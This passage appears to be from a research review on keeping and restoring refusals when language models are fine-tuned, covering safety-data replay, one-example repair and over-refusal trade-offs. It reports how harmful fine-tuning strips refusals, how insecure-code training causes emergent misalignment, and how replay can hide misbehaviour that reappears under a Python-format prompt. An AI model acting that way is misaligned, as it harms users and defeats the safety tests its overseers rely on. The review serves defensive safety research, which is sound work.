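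None of the models in these studies has more than 8 billion weights, and the longest controlled pretraining run was 600 billion tokens, about a tenth of Olmo 3's. Frontier models such as GPT-6 Astra have also been trained with this approach, but OpenAI lists the reasons for that model's better alignment without showing how much the pretraining data contributed.

The advantage of starting in pretraining could shrink as models grow. Li and colleagues compared their two kinds of reflection model at sizes from 135 million to 4 billion weights. The version with verdicts in pretraining judged safety better at every size, but the version trained on them only in post-training improved quickly with size and closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that adding the verdicts to the last part of pretraining may be enough for larger models.

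## Restoring and maintaining safety with a few examples

A company that runs the later training itself can preserve the model's refusals by mixing a little safety data into that training, or restore them by training the model briefly on safety data afterwards. In many experiments this took at most a few hundred examples, and in one case it took a single example.

### Mixing safety examples into a customer's data

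Replay keeps the model practising its old behaviour while it learns something new. Suppose a customer uploads 10,000 support tickets with good replies. The company then:

1. draws 300 examples from its own safety set, say 210 harmful requests with refusals and 90 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers;
2. shuffles them in with the tickets, so that they make up 2.9% of the 10,300 examples;
3. trains the model on the mixture as usual;
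4. tests it on harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and the customer's own task.

With a batch size of 32, one pass through the data takes 322 updates. The average batch contains 0.93 safety examples, and about 39% of batches contain none. The first 25 updates would still include about 23 safety examples, which matters because a model can stop refusing harmful requests that early.

When refusals are shorter than the other responses, their share of the examples overstates how much they count in training. If about 2% of the examples are refusals of 30 tokens and the other responses average 300, the refusals supply only 0.2% of the tokens the model learns to write. Many training programs average the loss over tokens, so a trainer may want to give the refusals extra weight.

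### Which examples protect best

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples to choose when only a few can be included. They added 50 to 1,000 examples from the safety dataset used in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture.

That set includes refusals of harmful instructions, safe answers to harmful instructions, answers to harmless instructions, and mistaken refusals of harmless instructions. In trials with 50 examples of a single kind, refusals of harmful instructions reduced harm the most. The team's behaviour-aware sampling therefore picks only those refusals, and one version draws them evenly from each category of harm. The table compares that version with random selection, using harmful requests strengthened with attacks.

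| Safety examples added | ASR, random choice | ASR, refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Choosing the examples well helped most at set sizes of 100 and 150, where it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about seven points. But a trainer could get the same result by adding more random examples, since 150 chosen examples appear to have done about as well as 200 random ones. Adding 50 examples takes little effort, so the stronger reason to keep the set small is over-refusal, which rose as the team added safety data.

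The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% more data, but the matching result came from another version of the method and used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

The main model also appears to be the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training to lose. If so, the table shows how to make a new assistant safe but is weaker evidence of how to preserve existing safety training. In a smaller test on Llama 3's instruction-tuned version, 100 chosen examples gave a harm score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.83 for random ones.

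### When the original safety data is secret

Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it in good faith usually can't replay the developer's safety data, because few developers publish it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had the model write a substitute. They prompted it to produce requests on safety topics, removed duplicates, noise and off-topic requests, and had it answer the rest. When a safety classifier flagged an answer as unsafe, they replaced it with a safe one, which worked better than discarding both the request and the answer.

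Their argument for this substitute rests on an identity. If the original safety data has requests x and responses y, then

KL(original data, substitute) = KL(original x, substitute x) + average KL(original y given x, model's y given x)

The first term measures how far the model's invented requests are from the developer's, and the second measures how far its answers are from those it learned. The second term should be small if the model learned its safety data well. It would presumably grow if fine-tuning damaged the model's refusals, which is a good reason to generate the data before fine-tuning.

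They fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, with safety data making up 10% of each training set. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after fine-tuning. Aegis, like BeaverTails, is a publicly available safety dataset.

| Model | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | Model's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
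| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

OLMo 2 was the only model whose original safety data was public. Replaying that data left 0.60% of its answers harmful, about the same as with the substitute data. But without either set, only 0.95% of its answers were harmful, so there was hardly any damage to prevent.

Mixing in BeaverTails was much worse than adding nothing for three of the four models. The problem may be the dataset's responses more than its requests, since Pham and colleagues got lower attack success rates after having a language model rewrite the responses as refusals.

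Replay also reduced harmful answers below their level before fine-tuning. Llama 3 initially gave harmful answers to 10.5% of the requests from WildJailbreak, and the rate fell below 1% during training on school mathematics with its own safety data mixed in. Replay therefore added new safety training as well as maintaining the old, and it could cause new over-refusal, which Fang and colleagues did not measure. One answer they cite as a failure was Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. A model that learns to refuse that request will score as safer even though it has become less useful to novelists.

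Accuracy on the new task usually fell by less than a point, but Mistral lost nine points on a pronoun-resolution test and four on medical questions.

### The price in wrong refusals

Replay can train a model on written refusals or train it to keep making the predictions it made before. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones, and compared several standard remedies. The best was a form of replay that stores the safe model's scores for possible next tokens and penalises the new model for moving away from them.

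Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two kinds of replay with this loss:

loss = task loss + β × loss on written responses + α × squared difference from the original scores

The researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on code, German summaries and science questions, one after another. Each stage used 5,000 task examples and the same 500 replay examples, of which 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows the average change in Mistral-7B from before the first stage to after the third.

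| Replay method | Change in ASR | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Written responses (β = 1, α = 0) | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Original scores (β = 0, α = 1) | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

Training on written refusals made Mistral far safer than it had been at the start, but also made it refuse harmless requests far more often. Matching the original scores kept the model's behavior close to the original, which is preferable if the original was good but also preserves its mistakes. The two methods differed in the same way on Llama-3-8B.

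The written refusals had a lot of weight in this experiment because the loss averaged task examples and replay examples separately. In any batch that contained both, the replay examples counted as much as the task examples, although they made up only 9% of the data. A smaller β might have achieved most of the safety with fewer wrong refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that task scores hardly changed when they combined both kinds of replay, so a customer who checks only the new skill could miss the wrong refusals.

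### Safety data before or during fine-tuning

Developers normally make a model safe and then fine-tune it for customers. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares this with training the base model on safety data and customer data together. The customer's 1,000 examples were school mathematics problems, with a varying share of harmful examples mixed in. The table gives the harmful score of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, where lower is safer.

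| Safety data | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, before fine-tuning | 4.9 | 48.1 | 78.2 | 79.8 |
| 5,000, before fine-tuning | 3.3 | 22.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10,000, before fine-tuning | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| 1,000, during fine-tuning | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

A larger initial safety set helped a good deal when 10% of the customer's data was harmful, but much less when 50% was. In every column, using 1,000 safety examples during fine-tuning worked better than using 10,000 beforehand. The model also learned the mathematics better when the examples were used during fine-tuning, reaching 47.9% accuracy rather than 39.9% in the 10% column.

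This is good evidence that the timing of safety data can matter more than its quantity, but the quantity was large. Safety data made up half of the combined training set, compared with 2.9% in the support-ticket example.

During joint training, the safety data and the customer's data pushed the weights in opposing directions in more than a third of measurements. Ham and colleagues therefore train a separate safe model, the refusal teacher, on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. The teacher filters out customer prompts whose internal representations are too similar to those of harmful requests. It also provides softer targets for the safety examples. An ordinary example might give "I" as the only correct next token, while the teacher might give "I" 70% and "Sorry" 25%. Such targets conflict less with the customer's task. Ham and colleagues report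 fewer harmful outputs and better task performance across several models, tasks and shares of harmful data.

### Repair with one example

A company can also train on safety data after fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each for ten passes on a single safety example. The example paired a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. The table shows the ASR at each stage.

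| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

(GPT-4.1 needed ten examples, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts no fewer.)

Repair worked about as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked after training on harmless database queries had raised Llama-3.1's attack success rate to 18.5%. Repair returned the rate to zero and left accuracy on the queries unchanged at 98.3%.

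The team searched 256 candidates to find the example, and the choice mattered. On Llama-2, refusals of vague requests such as "How can I cause damage?" brought the attack success rate to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice left it at 15.2%. Adding more examples did little to improve safety and noticeably reduced accuracy on the task.

They attribute this to refusals of different requests changing the weights in similar ways. They split the gradient from one safety example into simple components and found that the largest 20 in each layer accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared length, depending on the model. For the vague refusals, these components overlapped by 75% to 94% with those of the average gradient over all 256 examples, so training on a second refusal mostly repeats the effect of the first.

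Too strong a repair can also make a model refuse harmless requests. This happened when the team applied the same correction directly to the weights and made it about 20% too strong. Their main tests of the one-example repair measured task accuracy, general knowledge and chat quality, so they could easily miss moderate over-refusal.

### Reversing broader misbehaviour

A little good data can also restore behaviours other than refusal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to questions unrelated to programming.

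Wang and colleagues then trained the misaligned model on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, with a score of 0.5%, although neither the misalignment nor the test was specifically about health. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. They warn that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

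Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, checked whether such a repair is complete. They trained GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers was ten times higher, at 0.41%. The difference is real enough to worry about but small in absolute terms. With three runs of 100 answers to each of eight questions, it would be about ten misaligned answers compared with one.

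Mixing the good data in from the start hid far more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths good conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual questions, but 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt. So if a customer's data contains something bad, a model trained with replay may learn to behave badly only in the customer's setting, which a standard safety test doesn't cover.

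### What cheap repair shows

These results may mean that fine-tuning leaves a model's knowledge of harm in place and changes only whether the model acts on it. Guo and colleagues draw this conclusion because starting answers with a fixed refusal phrase restored some safety without further training. The one-example results offer some support, because Llama, Mistral and Qwen each ended slightly below their own original ASR. If the models had learned safety from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for Mistral's ASR to return to about 16% and Llama's to zero.

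That evidence would be stronger with a control that gives the same example to a model that never had safety training. Base models can also recognise many harmful requests and continue a refusal once it has begun, so one example might teach them to refuse. The comparison would show how much of the repair comes from recovering earlier safety training.

The other reading, which is compatible with the first, is that a behaviour so easily restored is just as easily removed. Zhang, He and colleagues found that the main directions of the safety gradient run nearly opposite to those of harmful training, so a short move in one direction restores refusal and reversing it removes refusal again. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open models. Adjusting single internal features returned misaligned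 models to nearly normal behaviour, but also made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers.

Testing whether a repair lasts requires another round of fine-tuning. The ASRs in the one-example table were measured right after the repair, so they again show only initial safety. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five cycles of harmful training and repair, using a preference method and fewer than 1,000 safety pairs. Repair worked in every cycle, but further harmful training undid it. Over the cycles, the damage became somewhat milder, but the repairs became less complete and the model's general ability fell slightly.

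So repair didn't make the model resistant to the next round of harmful training. Harmless training is more common, and a one-example repair might last longer there, but these experiments didn't test that. A cautious company would replay safety data or repair the model every time it fine-tunes. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two models on their three tasks in all six orders without replay, and in every order both models ended up less safe than they started.

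### Who has to cooperate

All of these methods depend on the person training the model to apply them. Alssum and colleagues assume a fine-tuning service in which the provider controls the safety training and the later fine-tuning, and the customer controls only the data. The provider can add replay to every job, then repair the resulting model and test it before release. A hospital that downloads an open model and wants it to stay safe can do the same, using safety examples the model writes itself. A company can also repair a model of uncertain origin before using it.

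Someone who has the model's weights and wants to remove its refusals can leave the safety examples out of the fine-tuning data. If a company has already repaired the model, that person can fine-tune it again.
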